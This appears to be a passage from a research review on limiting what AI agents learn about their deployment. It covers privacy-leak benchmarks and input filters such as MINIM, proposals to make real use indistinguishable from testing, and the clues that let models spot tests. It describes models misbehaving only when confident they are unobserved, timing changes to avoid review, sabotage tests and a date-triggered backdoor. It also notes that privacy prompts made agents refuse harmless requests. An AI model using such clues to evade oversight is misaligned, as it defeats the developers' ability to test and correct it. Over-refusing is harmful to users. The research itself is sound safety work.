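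Either approach can keep a complaining customer's name out of a public bug report, but their effects differ when the information is about the agent's deployment. Suppose the billing agent reads on an internal page that nobody reviews changes at weekends. If a developer tells it never to mention review arrangements, its messages will reveal nothing about them. But it can still choose a Saturday to make a change that a reviewer might reject, and only withholding the fact prevents that.

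Most privacy tests for agents examine what the agent passes on, so an agent could get a perfect score while knowing everything about its deployment.

### What models say about privacy and what they do

*AGENTDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of three sites: an online shop, a forum like Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. Each task came with a document, such as a chat or an email thread, that mixed the information the agent needed with sensitive facts it didn't need. In one task, an agent had to comment on a proposed code change after reading a conversation between colleagues. It correctly approved the change, but its comment also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence.

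GPT-4o checked everything the agents did for the sensitive facts. An agent's privacy score is the share of tasks in which it revealed none of them. The researchers also asked five of the models directly whether it would be acceptable to share those facts for the task. They then repeated the tasks with a privacy prompt. It told the agent to use as little of the document as possible, listed kinds of sensitive information, and included worked examples.

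| Model | Privacy score when asked | Privacy score when acting | Acting, with privacy prompt | Tasks completed | Completed, with privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 63.8% | 91.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.0% | 54.1% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 74.8% | 89.4% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 74.8% | 88.2% | 92.3% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.7% | 88.2% | 93.9% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
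| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not asked | 90.2% | 93.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much more careful about privacy when answering questions than when acting. GPT-4 Turbo showed almost no gap, and the two Llama models did better when acting. Zharmagambetov and colleagues describe a large gap for all five models, but their comparison appears to use the agents' task completion rates instead of their privacy scores.

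With the privacy prompt, every model leaked less but also completed fewer tasks. The researchers found that completion fell mostly because agents refused harmless requests, such as commenting on a post. Some of the drop in leaks may come from agents failing tasks, since an agent that never reaches the comment box has little chance to reveal anything in it.

The prompt helped most with forum posts. Of the 96 tasks that involved writing a post, at least one model leaked something in 89 without the prompt and 18 with it. In one of the tasks without the prompt, an agent pasted a couple's conversation, including their names and an employer, into a post that was supposed to be anonymous. The prompt did not help with GitLab comments, where the number of tasks with a leak went from 10 of 20 to 11 of 20.

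### Newer agents finish the work and still overshare

The models in that experiment are now old, and they completed fewer than half of their tasks. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 2,150 jobs that each required several tools. It recorded which tools needed each sensitive fact in a job, but did not show the agents these rules. In a medical job, for example, the payment tool needs the last digits of the patient's card, but the tool that hands the case to another team needs only the case's status and next steps.

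On the 1,150 jobs that the researchers wrote, the agents scored 92.2% to 97.7% for task success. They also sent a tool a fact it did not need in 16.5% to 28.6% of the cases where they could have. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both did this in about 18% of those cases. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.6-plus, which had the highest task success, were among those that did it most often, at about 27%.

Agents overshared mostly in free text. They put facts into support tickets in 51% of the cases where they should have left them out. More than 80% of the message, description and work-note fields they filled in contained at least one fact that did not belong there. In one medical job, GPT-5.5 wrote the patient's name, phone number, symptom, insurance type and card digits into an administrative summary and the handoff to another team. A second agent that picked up the case from there would learn all of this too,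 even if it was meant to know less.

Leaks become more likely over longer assignments. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) introduces PrivacyBench, a test made up of 986 sequences of four to eight tasks involving email, calendars and notes. Depending on the model, agents revealed nothing improper in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. Chance alone would produce a similar drop, because if failures were independent, an agent that leaked nothing in 89.5% of tasks would get through six without a leak about 51% of the time.

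Between 86% and 92% of the leaks happened in tasks that the agent completed, so a developer who checks only for task completion would miss them. A simple instruction to protect privacy changed the share of tasks handled carefully by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash the share fell from 89.5% to 86.3%. The earlier experiment's prompt had a larger effect, possibly because it included worked examples. PrivacyBench contains no labels such as "confidential", so an agent has to work out from the situation who may know what.

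Agents do much better when someone tells them exactly what to protect. In *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), each model received a written privacy policy and then talked to another model that tried to extract the protected details. The leading models withheld over 99% of them. Small models that people can run on their own devices did worse, and the weakest revealed more than half. Some models protected privacy partly by sharing too little. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, withheld 98% of the protected details but shared only 75% of those the task required.

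These results suggest that strong models can follow a clear rule about what to withhold, but without one they often misjudge what a task requires. Models in the prompt experiments had the same difficulty.

An agent can also reveal information through its actions. *SPILLage* (2026) examined 1,080 runs on live shopping sites and found that agents overshared five times as often through their behaviour as through text. For example, an agent that knows about its user's illness could reveal it by clicking on a category of medical products.

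### Checking what the agent sends

A developer can put software between the agent and its tools instead of relying on the agent's judgment. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near an oncologist's office. The agent sends the weather service the name and full address of a cancer centre, although the service needs only the city. In 20 everyday requests like this one, three models included unnecessary sensitive details in 81% to 88% of their tool calls. Explicit privacy instructions lowered this to between 36% and 76%.

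Li and Xu's software rewrites each call before it is sent. It deletes optional fields, replaces an address with a city, shortens ZIP codes or substitutes invented values. On 307 calls from three models, it cut the researchers' measure of privacy cost by 81% to 92%, and every rewritten call still had a valid form. But when Li and Xu ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, only 16 gave equivalent results. The other four were map requests that needed the addresses the software had removed.

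*GapLeak* (2026) describes a similar check for web forms. Web agents told to share only what they were authorized to share were more compliant but completed fewer tasks, and they managed both compliance and completion in only 6 of 64 cases. The paper instead uses a separate model to compare each form with the material the user has authorized and clear any optional field that goes beyond it. This removed most unauthorized disclosures without affecting task completion. Required fields go through unchanged, even if they contain unauthorized information, because editing them could make the task fail.

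Staab and colleagues instead check the agent's plan. Their system works out who would receive each fact and what the recipient could infer from it, then passes an approved plan to a second instance of the model. The share of sequences without a leak rose from 14.6% to 69.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, while its average task score fell from 0.90 to 0.72. The planning model has to read all the sensitive material to make these decisions.

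All three methods protect information from outsiders, but none limits what the agent knows. A developer could use them to keep the company's name out of the billing agent's web searches, but the agent would still know which company it worked for.

### Choosing the data before the agent starts

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to withhold information from the agent itself. It studies a personal assistant that holds 26 details about its user, such as age, medication and social security number. The assistant answers questions from outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. A dishonest outsider can invent a situation that seems to justify sharing everything. In one example, the outsider claims that alien invaders will attack Earth unless the assistant reveals the user's age.

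An assistant based on Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it should have withheld when outsiders asked ordinary questions, but a single manipulative question cut this to 45%. The researchers then divided the work between two models. One reads the user's task and the full profile, and selects the details that the task requires. The other talks to the outsider and receives only the selection:

selection = M(task, profile)

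answer = A(question, task, selection)

The outsider's question does not appear in the first line, so it cannot influence what M selects. Even if the outsider misleads A, A can reveal only what M selected. This arrangement protected 97% of the data under the same attack. If an honest outsider needs more data, the assistant can ask the user to approve sharing it.

The same design could limit the deployment information an agent receives. A model that only selects facts could read the company's full records and give a short list to the agent that does the work. The selecting model would have a lot of information about the deployment but no tools to act on it.

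Zharmagambetov and colleagues tried a simple version of this with their web tasks, using GPT-4o to remove unnecessary information from the document before the agent started. With GPT-4o as the agent too, the privacy score rose from 63.8% to 85.8%. The completion rate fell from 45.5% to 42.7%, a difference of about seven tasks that could be chance. The researchers considered the result unsatisfactory because the privacy prompt had raised the privacy score to 91.5%. But the filter is more useful for limiting what the agent knows, since an agent that follows a privacy prompt has still read the whole document. The remaining leaks were probably facts that the filter had missed.

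Both experiments gave the selecting model all the information at the start. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists unsolved problems for agents that gather information as they go: determining what data a task described in everyday language requires, keeping irrelevant data out of the model's working context, and setting permissions for tools before knowing exactly what the tools will need.

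### Scoring every element of a page

MINIM, a system by Yu and colleagues, filters each page as the agent reaches it, replacing or removing details instead of adding noise. Many web agents read a page as an accessibility tree, a structured text version that browsers produce for screen readers. The tree lists every element on the page, such as a heading or a button, with its text and its position in the layout. Agents commonly send the whole tree to a model on a remote server, including notifications and other material unrelated to the task. MINIM runs on the user's device and edits the tree before the agent sends it.

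For each element, MINIM predicts two scores from 0 to 10. Sensitivity, s, is how harmful it would be to disclose the element, whatever the task. Necessity, n, is how much the current task depends on it. A fixed rule then determines what happens to the element:

- if n is below 1, MINIM removes it;
- if n is at least 1 and s is at least 5, MINIM masks it, leaving the element in place but replacing its sensitive content with a placeholder such as [REDACTED];
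- if n is at least 1 and s is below 5, MINIM keeps it unchanged.

Yu and colleagues call the middle option abstraction, but it replaces the original value with a placeholder that contains no information about it. Replacing a city with its country would keep some of that information.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's question about a product, and a notification with a login code happens to be on the screen. With invented scores, the rule would work like this:

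| Element | Sensitivity | Necessity | Result | Weight of a necessity error in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's question | 3 | 10 | Kept | 1.00 |
| Reply button | 1 | 10 | Kept | 1.00 |
| Customer's email address | 7 | 5 | Masked | 1.35 |
| Login code | 10 | 0 | Removed | 2.00 |
| Links at the foot of the page | 0 | 0 | Removed | 1.00 |

The last column comes from the training loss, the total error that training tries to make as small as possible. For a whole page, the loss is

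L = Σ |s − ŝ| + α Σ [1 + λ × (s/10) × (1 − n/10)] × |n − n̂|

Here s and n are the correct scores, and ŝ and n̂ are MINIM's predictions. The researchers set α and λ to 1. The first sum adds up the errors in sensitivity. The second adds up the errors in necessity, each multiplied by the weight in square brackets, which is highest for elements that are both sensitive and irrelevant. A necessity error on the login code therefore counts twice as much as one on the links. Since the code's correct necessity is 0, the only possible error is to rate it too high, which could expose the code.

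The model that makes these predictions is small and is not a language model. It combines the text of each element with information about neighbouring elements. The data come from 150 pages of a shop, Reddit and Gmail, paired with 27 kinds of task. MINIM's training set has 4,741 combinations of page and task, and its test set has another 662.

### How much of the page survives

MINIM kept 12% of the elements in the test, including those it masked. The table compares it with sending the whole page and with three simpler filters that each kept 20%. "Critical" elements are those with a correct necessity of at least 7, and "critical controls" are the buttons and input fields among them. Leakage counts only elements that are irrelevant to the task, weighted by their sensitivity and length.

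| What the remote model receives | Critical elements left | Critical controls left | Leakage compared with the whole page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MINIM's selection | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.1% |
| The 20% with the highest necessity | 94.5% | 97.3% | 20.3% |
| The 20% with the lowest sensitivity | 4.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |
| A random 20% | 22.8% | 23.5% | 19.7% |

Filtering by sensitivity alone works very badly, because the least sensitive parts of a page are mostly empty layout. Filtering by necessity alone preserves what the task requires nearly as well as MINIM does, but leaks twice as much. MINIM may leak less partly because it sends fewer elements. About 86% of the elements in the training data were irrelevant to the task, and many of those held no information, so keeping 12% is less drastic than it sounds.

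Yu and colleagues also had seven language models score the elements. These models kept between 26% and 35% of each page and leaked between 19% and 31%, but they also kept slightly more of the critical elements. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, kept and leaked the most. MINIM leaked much more on Reddit (13.5%) than on Gmail (1.9%) or the shop (0.9%). The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of telling public discussion from private identifiers in users' posts.

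### A stricter filter

Raising the necessity threshold above 1 makes the filter stricter. The researchers tried thresholds from 0 to 10. Leakage fell steadily as the threshold rose, but above about 3, the share of critical elements left on the page also fell quickly. The results barely changed between 0.8 and 1.5.

Every critical element has a correct necessity score of at least 7, so a perfect scorer could use any threshold up to 7 without removing one. MINIM lost critical elements rapidly as the threshold rose above 3, which means it scored many of them far too low. Even with the threshold at 1, it removed about 5% of them.

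The choice of threshold also depends on how much the developer values privacy. Yu and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the share of critical elements kept minus half the leakage. They would therefore give up one percentage point of critical elements only if leakage fell by at least two. A developer who cared more about limiting what the agent knows could give leakage more weight and use the resulting higher threshold without retraining MINIM.

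### Masking compared with removal

To test what masking adds, the researchers had MINIM remove every element it would have masked. It then kept 96.5% of critical controls instead of 99.3%, and 90.5% of critical elements instead of 94.9%. Leakage fell only slightly, from 10.1% to 9.9%. They conclude that agents need an option between showing an element and removing it.

The conclusion is plausible for input fields. An agent that can see where an address belongs can direct software on the user's device to fill it in, but not if the field has been removed from the page. The experiment is weaker evidence about text that the agent has to read, because it counts a masked element as preserved. One of the 27 tasks is to extract a login code. If the code is rated necessary and highly sensitive, the rule masks it and the experiment would record a success, even though an agent that sees only [REDACTED]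 cannot report the code. The same problem affects private messages, which have a sensitivity of 8 in the researchers' scoring guide, so MINIM can be expected to mask a private message even when the task is to answer it.

The experiment also doesn't show how well masking protects privacy. When the researchers left visible all the content that masking would hide, leakage rose only from 10.10% to 10.14%. The leakage measure doesn't count sensitive content that a task requires, which is what masking is meant to protect.

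### What the MINIM experiment did not test

Yu and colleagues measured which elements survived filtering but did not test agents on tasks using the filtered pages. Such tests can matter, as the map requests that failed after ToolMinimize rewrote them show. Small losses could also add up over a long job. If MINIM had an independent 0.7% chance of losing each critical control, an agent that needed 50 of them would find them all only about 70% of the time.

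The researchers inserted artificial login codes, password prompts, Slack notifications and email previews into the pages before dividing them into training and test data. MINIM hid more than 99.9% of the inserted codes, passwords and Slack notifications, but it had been trained on the same kinds of secret, and real pages contain sensitive details in less predictable forms.

The experiment also treated each page separately. Small disclosures add up over a long job, as privacy losses do over repeated census releases, but the researchers leave this to future work. They assume that no page contains text designed to manipulate the agent.

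### Filtering deployment information

MINIM removes anything the task does not require, whether or not the detail is identified as sensitive. This gives it an advantage over filters that look for names and addresses, because it does not need a list of everything that could reveal a deployment. If the billing agent opened the company's invoicing system in a browser, MINIM might remove the colleagues' notifications, the logged-in engineer's name and the links to other departments.

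For details that the task requires, MINIM depends on the sensitivity score, which the researchers designed for personal information. Their guide gives generic timestamps a low score, although an agent could learn a good deal about its deployment from a date. A developer would need new training data in which dates, server names and statements about oversight count as sensitive.

Filtering by necessity score could also remove something the agent should see. An agent can correct an invoice without reading a banner that warns "You are editing live data", so the filter might give the banner a necessity of 0 and remove it. A developer could exempt warnings from the filter or, better, block dangerous actions so that safety doesn't depend on the agent reading the warnings.

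The filter must also cover everything the agent can see. Some of the agents that Zharmagambetov and colleagues tested received a screenshot along with the accessibility tree, and Claude worked from screenshots alone. If MINIM edited only the tree, those agents could still read the removed details in the screenshot.

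## A proposal to make real use look like testing

A filter like MINIM removes whatever a task does not need. A developer could instead withhold from real jobs anything that tests cannot reproduce, so that an agent in real use sees only what it could also have seen in a test. The idea comes from 2026 essays by Vojta Kovařík, a computer scientist at the Czech Technical University in Prague, and co-authors. They doubt that it can work for the most important jobs. Their essays continue a position paper by Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025), *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*.

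### Why recognizing real use matters more

Evaluation awareness has to be almost perfect to make tests useless. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, testers will catch it as soon as it misses one. Deployment awareness can make tests useless even when it is rare. If a model behaves badly only when it is sure that a situation is real, no test will reveal this, because no test contains such a situation. The essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness* gives the example of a model that becomes confident it is in a real situation in only 1% of high-stakes deployments.

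The essay uses a simple model that distinguishes a situation from the AI's view of it, meaning what the AI observes. Two situations can produce the same view, in which case the AI cannot tell them apart. Deployment awareness arises from views that occur in real use but never in testing. If the AI reasons flawlessly about its own position, preventing this awareness requires that every real situation have a matching test that gives the AI the same view. According to the essay, that means artificially limiting how much the AI sees in deployment, spending an unrealistic amount on tests, or using a less capable AI.

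Developers can also make tests look more like real use, as Williams and colleagues did by building tests from real conversations. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, however, traditional tests are still better for severe but rare risks, which a sample of past conversations may not contain. Kovařík and co-authors worry most about these cases.

### Why rich detail is evidence of real use

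In a companion essay, *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?*, Vojta Kovařík and co-authors argue that an AI could recognize real use by estimating how much it would cost to fake. Asking an AI a single question about a moral dilemma takes a tester a minute, and running a known benchmark may cost a few hundred dollars. An outsider would have to spend an immense amount to invent a large, consistent set of a company's internal records. An AI that sees such records can infer that the job is either real or a test by someone with access to the company.

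Faking facts takes a lot of work because a tester has to keep each one consistent with all the others. Twenty facts form 190 pairs that could conflict, and 200 facts form 19,900. Hiding the date from an agent with web access, for example, takes more than editing every date, since online shops advertise Christmas goods in winter and some sites publish cryptographically signed times. The AI needs to notice only a few facts that don't fit.

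Another essay in the series, *Entanglement Between an AI and Its Environment*, distinguishes the information an agent receives from the minimum its task requires. A chess-playing robot with a camera sees the whole room, but a program can recommend moves after reading only the moves so far. The minimum depends on how good the result has to be. If an estimate of a project's cost can be off by $1,000, rounding each expense to the nearest $100 may be acceptable. Holiday recommendations can still be useful when many details are missing, but a tax return will be wrong if it leaves out one invoice. The essay adds that more capable models need less information for the same task, which fits the finding by Zhou and colleagues that stronger models generally needed fewer personal details.

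Kovařík and co-authors suspect, but have not proved, that the most important work, such as curing cancer or running a company, needs too much information for anyone to fake. *Open Problems*, their list of research questions, says they still lack good definitions of the minimum information and of an indistinguishable test. They acknowledge that some famous mathematical problems are important but need little information about the world.

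Their argument is weaker when a company tests an agent on its own work, because the company already has the detail. The billing company could give an agent the real project files and ask it to fix last year's invoice fault, but it would have to hide the later repair, any emails about it and other signs that the work was finished. Kovařík and co-authors consider this kind of testing the most promising countermeasure, although it cannot cover situations the company has never been in.

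### Restricting tests and real use alike

A developer who restricts information only during tests makes it easier for agents to tell tests from real use. If agents have web access in real use but never in high-stakes tests, web access shows that a job is real. The same limits therefore have to apply to both. Kovařík and co-authors give the example of testers who can fake only low-resolution video. The developer would then lower the resolution of the real cameras, which would make the agent somewhat worse at its work. Kovařík and co-authors also consider giving agents only what they need to know, but expect staff under time pressure to approve whatever an agent asks for.

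Kovařík and co-authors reject adding deliberate errors to real jobs to make them resemble flawed tests. Developers can copy only the flaws they know about, and they cannot put errors into facts the task depends on. An agent could therefore ignore unimportant errors and look for inconsistencies in the important facts.

### The objection that consequences matter more

Bronson Schoen, who studies how models reason about oversight, objected in a comment on the deployment awareness essay that a model with bad aims would care less about whether it is in a test than about the consequences of its actions, including whether anyone would notice them, whether developers would retrain the model because of them, and what they would achieve. Real use can be closely monitored, and a test can affect real people, as when a company tests a new version on some of its customers. The essay also makes this point.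 Schoen thinks this makes a separate concept of deployment awareness unnecessary. Kovařík mostly agreed, but finds the term useful for readers who have heard only of evaluation awareness.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) gives the example of a model that handles data with strict retention rules and concludes that its actions are less likely to be logged. That conclusion is about oversight, and the model could reach it without considering whether it is being tested. In samples of OpenAI's traffic, reviewers confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT turns. None of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment environment. This is only mildly reassuring, because models do not always write down what they notice.

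The objection implies that a developer should hide more than whether a job is real. A real job that looks like a test may still reveal that nobody reviews changes at weekends, so the developer would have to hide that too, for example by running some tests whose instructions mention no reviewer. Schoen warns that a list of facts to hide could always omit the distinction that turns out to matter. k-anonymity has the same weakness when nobody has recognized a quasi-identifier.

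### Matching every real job to a test

k-anonymity hides each record among others that look the same. By analogy, a developer could require every view that an agent gets in deployment to occur in at least one test as well. Suppose a developer has four real jobs and two tests, all invented here:

| Job | Organization | Date | Past changes on file | Can publish code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A | Billing firm, Lyon | 3 November 2026 | 4,812 | No |
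| Real B | Billing firm, Lille | 9 November 2026 | 2,950 | Yes |
| Real C | Hospital, Leeds | 17 November 2026 | 7,204 | No |
| Real D | Billing firm, Nantes | 24 November 2026 | 3,377 | No |
| Test E | Billing firm, Paris | 2 June 2026 | 40 | No |
| Test F | Hospital, York | 2 June 2026 | 40 | No |

At the start, no real job looks like a test. The developer then generalizes or removes one column at a time in both the tests and the real jobs.

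| Step | Real jobs that match a test | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organization becomes industry and country | None | Follow the organization's own conventions |
| 2. Date becomes year | None | Check whether a recent software update applies |
| 3. Project history disappears | A, C and D | See when and why a fault arose |
| 4. Publishing tool disappears | All four | Publish its own repair |

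The first two steps deprive the agent of useful information without making real use look like testing, because the length of the project history still identifies every real job. The fourth step is avoidable, since the developer could leave the publishing tool in place and add a test in which it connects to a dummy server. This would take some work but would not make the agent less useful.

Real jobs far outnumber tests. A reader commenting on the essay *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* argues that, with a billion deployments, a much smaller number of tests cannot show how revealing the most revealing deployment will be. Generalization helps because the developer has to match each distinct view instead of each job. If an agent sees only ten yes-or-no details, there are at most 1,024 views to cover. With 20 details there can be more than a million,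 so long sessions cause the same problem for this approach as wide tables do for k-anonymity.

### Limiting how confident the agent can become

An agent can still make a good guess when a real job looks the same as a test. For example, jobs A, B, D and E look the same after the fourth step. If all six jobs are equally likely, an agent in one of these four has a 75% chance of being in a real job.

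Differential privacy suggests a stricter rule that compares how often a view occurs in real use and in tests:

P(view | real) / P(view | test) ≤ e^ε

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a situation is real, after the agent has seen the view, are

odds after = odds before × P(view | real) / P(view | test)

The odds can therefore grow by at most a factor of e^ε. In the example, three of the four real jobs and one of the two tests produce the billing firm's view, so the ratio is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and ε must be at least 0.41. The odds were 4 to 2 before the agent saw the view and are 3 to 1 afterwards. If the developer ran three billing tests for every hospital test, the ratio would be 1 and seeing the view would not change the odds. If a view never occurs in tests, the ratio is infinite and no value of ε is large enough.

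This rule limits only deployment awareness. To limit evaluation awareness too, the developer would also have to apply the rule with "real" and "test" swapped. Obvious tests are still a problem under the one-sided rule, because they do not help hide real jobs. If 90% of tests produce views that never occur in real use, only the remaining 10% can match real jobs, so ε must be at least 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

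Ordinary differential privacy protects one person's record, but whether a job is real is a fact about the whole situation. *Attribute Privacy* (Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings, 2020) defines privacy for facts of this kind, such as a hospital's death rate rather than one patient's presence in its data. It uses the Pufferfish framework, in which the data holder lists pairs of statements, and an observer should not be able to tell which statement in a pair is true. A developer could list "real" and "test" as one pair and "reviewed" and "not reviewed" as another, which would partly meet Schoen's objection.

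### Fifty small clues

Even with a strict limit on each step, an agent can learn a lot over a long job. If ε is 0.1 per step, one step can raise the agent's odds that its situation is real by about 11%. After 50 steps, the total ε is 5 and the odds can be e^5, or about 148, times what they were at the start. An agent that began with even odds could then be 99.3% sure.

| Steps at ε = 0.1 | Largest increase in the odds | Highest confidence from even odds | Highest confidence if 1 job in 10 is real |
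|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 2.7 times | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 7.4 times | 88.1% | 45.1% |
| 50 | 148 times | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| 100 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 99.96% |

These are the highest values the rule allows, and most jobs would stay well below them. Suppose each step gives one independent yes-or-no clue that points the right way 52.5% of the time, the most that ε = 0.1 allows when the rule applies in both directions. After 50 steps of a typical real job, the agent would be only about 56% sure that the job was real. But in about 4 real jobs in 1,000, enough clues would point the right way to make it at least 90% sure. That is nearly 4,000 cases in a million real jobs, and the argument about deployment awareness concerns rare cases like these.

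Suppose an agent starts out thinking that a job is equally likely to be a test or real. To keep it below 90% confidence about which it is, the total ε has to stay below 2.2. Split evenly over a job with 200 tool results, that is 0.011 for each. A yes-or-no detail that occurs in 50% of tests could then occur in at most about 50.6% of real jobs. A developer would need records of roughly 38,000 jobs to measure one such share to within half a percentage point.

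The limits for each step can be added up only if each limit accounts for everything the agent has already seen. Suppose an agent finds an invoice number in a database and later finds one in an email. Each number could be equally likely in tests and in real use, so neither reveals anything alone. But if the two always match in real projects and never match in carelessly built tests, together they reveal whether the agent is being tested. In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) prove that under Pufferfish and similar privacy definitions, a method can leak nothing when used once and still have a good chance of revealing the entire database when used twice. They show that limits like those of differential privacy are needed to prevent this. The invoice example also shows why faking takes effort, since inconsistent details can give a test away.

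The rule doesn't affect how confident the agent is, before reading anything, that a job is real. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and then a million real jobs, an agent that knows these numbers can start out 99.9% sure that any given job is real. Running one test for every real job would make the odds even, but it would be expensive.

Current models do not seem to start from that assumption. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models whose system prompt described a real deployment still indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. With an empty system prompt, they did so about as often or more. Withholding context may therefore make real jobs seem more like tests to these models, as the proposal intends. But it could also make them behave worse in those jobs, since all six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied behaved worse in tests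 than in similar real work.

### What the limit would not do

Limiting an agent's knowledge can make tests better at predicting its behaviour, though it does not give the agent good aims. An agent can respond only to what it sees, so if the rule covers everything it sees in a job, any action is at most e^ε times as likely in real use as in testing. With a total ε of 5, an action that occurs in 1 test in 10,000 could occur in up to 1.5% of real jobs.

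Even with an ε of 0, passing the tests would not rule out rare misconduct, which can occur without the model recognizing its situation. If 1,000 tests reveal no misconduct, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean about 3,000 cases in a million real jobs. Developers would therefore still need to monitor what agents do after release and limit the harm any one action can cause.

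Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, derives a related limit on how far a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour in real use:

difference in expected harm ≤ B × √(2I)

B is the greatest possible harm, and I is the average amount of information in the agent's view about whether it is in a test. When I is 0, expected harm must be the same in testing and real use. When the agent can tell for certain from its view which one it is in, and the two are equally likely, I is 0.69 and the formula gives 1.18 × B. That is more than the greatest possible harm, so the formula sets no useful limit.

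### No direct trial yet

Researchers do not appear to have published any experiment in which they generalized or blurred deployment information in real jobs and then measured whether agents could still recognize real use. *Entanglement Between an AI and Its Environment* says that developers have "not yet started" to reduce what deployed AIs see to make them easier to test.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments come closest, but they changed the models instead of their inputs. The training penalized two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, whenever a classifier could read a particular cue from their internal activity. The cues stood in for the difference between testing and real use. In one case, a model had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2026. The training had no effect on this behaviour in Qwen. In Llama, moderate training suppressed it, but it returned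 under stronger training. Another cue was a debug mode in which the models revealed a memorized secret. For that cue, the training worked cleanly in Qwen but gave unstable results in Llama. Removing a cue from a model's internal activity therefore seems unreliable, at least in small models. The results don't show what would happen if the cue never reached the model.

Developers can already check whether a proposed limit fails. Under differential privacy, an observer's rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times its rate of false alarms, a result that *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) credits to Wasserman and Zhou. If a model recognized 90% of real jobs and mistook 1% of tests for real ones, the ratio would be 90, so ε for those tests would be at least about 4.5.

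A low ratio would be weaker evidence, because a different observer might do better. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes having human experts explore realistic copies of both settings as observers, with the help of trusted software. Researchers would then train a classifier on the records. According to the essay, this would be expensive, and models might know better than people where to look.

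Kovařík and co-authors have also designed an experiment on hiding the date from an agent. The agent would search the web while software altered the results to make the date seem a week later. The easiest version covers a single software project, and harder ones extend to a company's internal systems and then the whole internet. *Open Problems* lists the experiment as not yet implemented.

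## Coding agents asked to tell tests from real use

There has been no direct trial, so the closest measurements come from groups that have made tests look more like real jobs. Their experiments show which details let an agent recognize a test, but they are only indirect evidence about the more dangerous ability to recognize real use. Most of the experiments use coding agents, whose sessions are easy to record and imitate.

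### Test sessions modelled on Claude Code

In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research while working inside an AI company. It built its tests on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another. The auditor writes the tested model's system prompt, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. On its own, the auditor sometimes invented suspiciously convenient tools, returned obviously fake results or behaved unlike a real user.

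To make the tests more realistic, the researchers intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic and worked out its tools, the pattern of its requests and how it manages a long session. They then gave the auditor a fixed set of tools and a detailed system prompt modelled on these findings.

They also needed to separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the job, so they collected three sets of transcripts:

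- real sessions, in which the institute's staff had used Claude Code for their own work;
- re-creations, in which the auditor simulated the same tasks from a language model's summaries of the real sessions;
- sabotage tests, in which the tested model had a chance to spoil safety research without anyone noticing.

Real sessions and re-creations contain the same kinds of task, so a model can tell them apart only by flaws in the simulation. The sabotage tests use the same simulation as the re-creations but different tasks.

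The researchers questioned the models in two ways. In a pairwise comparison, a model read two transcripts from different sets, in random order, and chose the one more likely to be a test. In post-hoc questioning, they loaded one transcript into the model's context, as if the model had just done the work, and asked whether it had been a test.

On ordinary tasks, the models could barely tell re-creations from real sessions. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked out the re-creation in 62% of pairs, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When questioned afterward, the models labeled re-creations as tests about as often as they did real sessions.

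One weakness of this comparison is that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the real sessions, whereas each model judged its own simulated sessions. Differences in style could have helped or misled the models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) later found that which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All six models they asked, regardless of which company made them, rated real sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like.

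### Clues in the environment and clues in the task

Even with the improved simulation, every model the institute questioned found the sabotage tests more test-like than real sessions. In their reasoning, the models often noted that the test situations were more sensitive and had higher stakes.

Task clues come from what the agent is asked to do, while environment clues come from its surroundings, such as its tools, their results and the way the user writes. If a billing agent found a server named "dummy-server-1", that would be an environment clue, which a developer could remove by renaming the server. A request to turn off the log of the agent's own actions would be a task clue, and renaming servers would not hide it.

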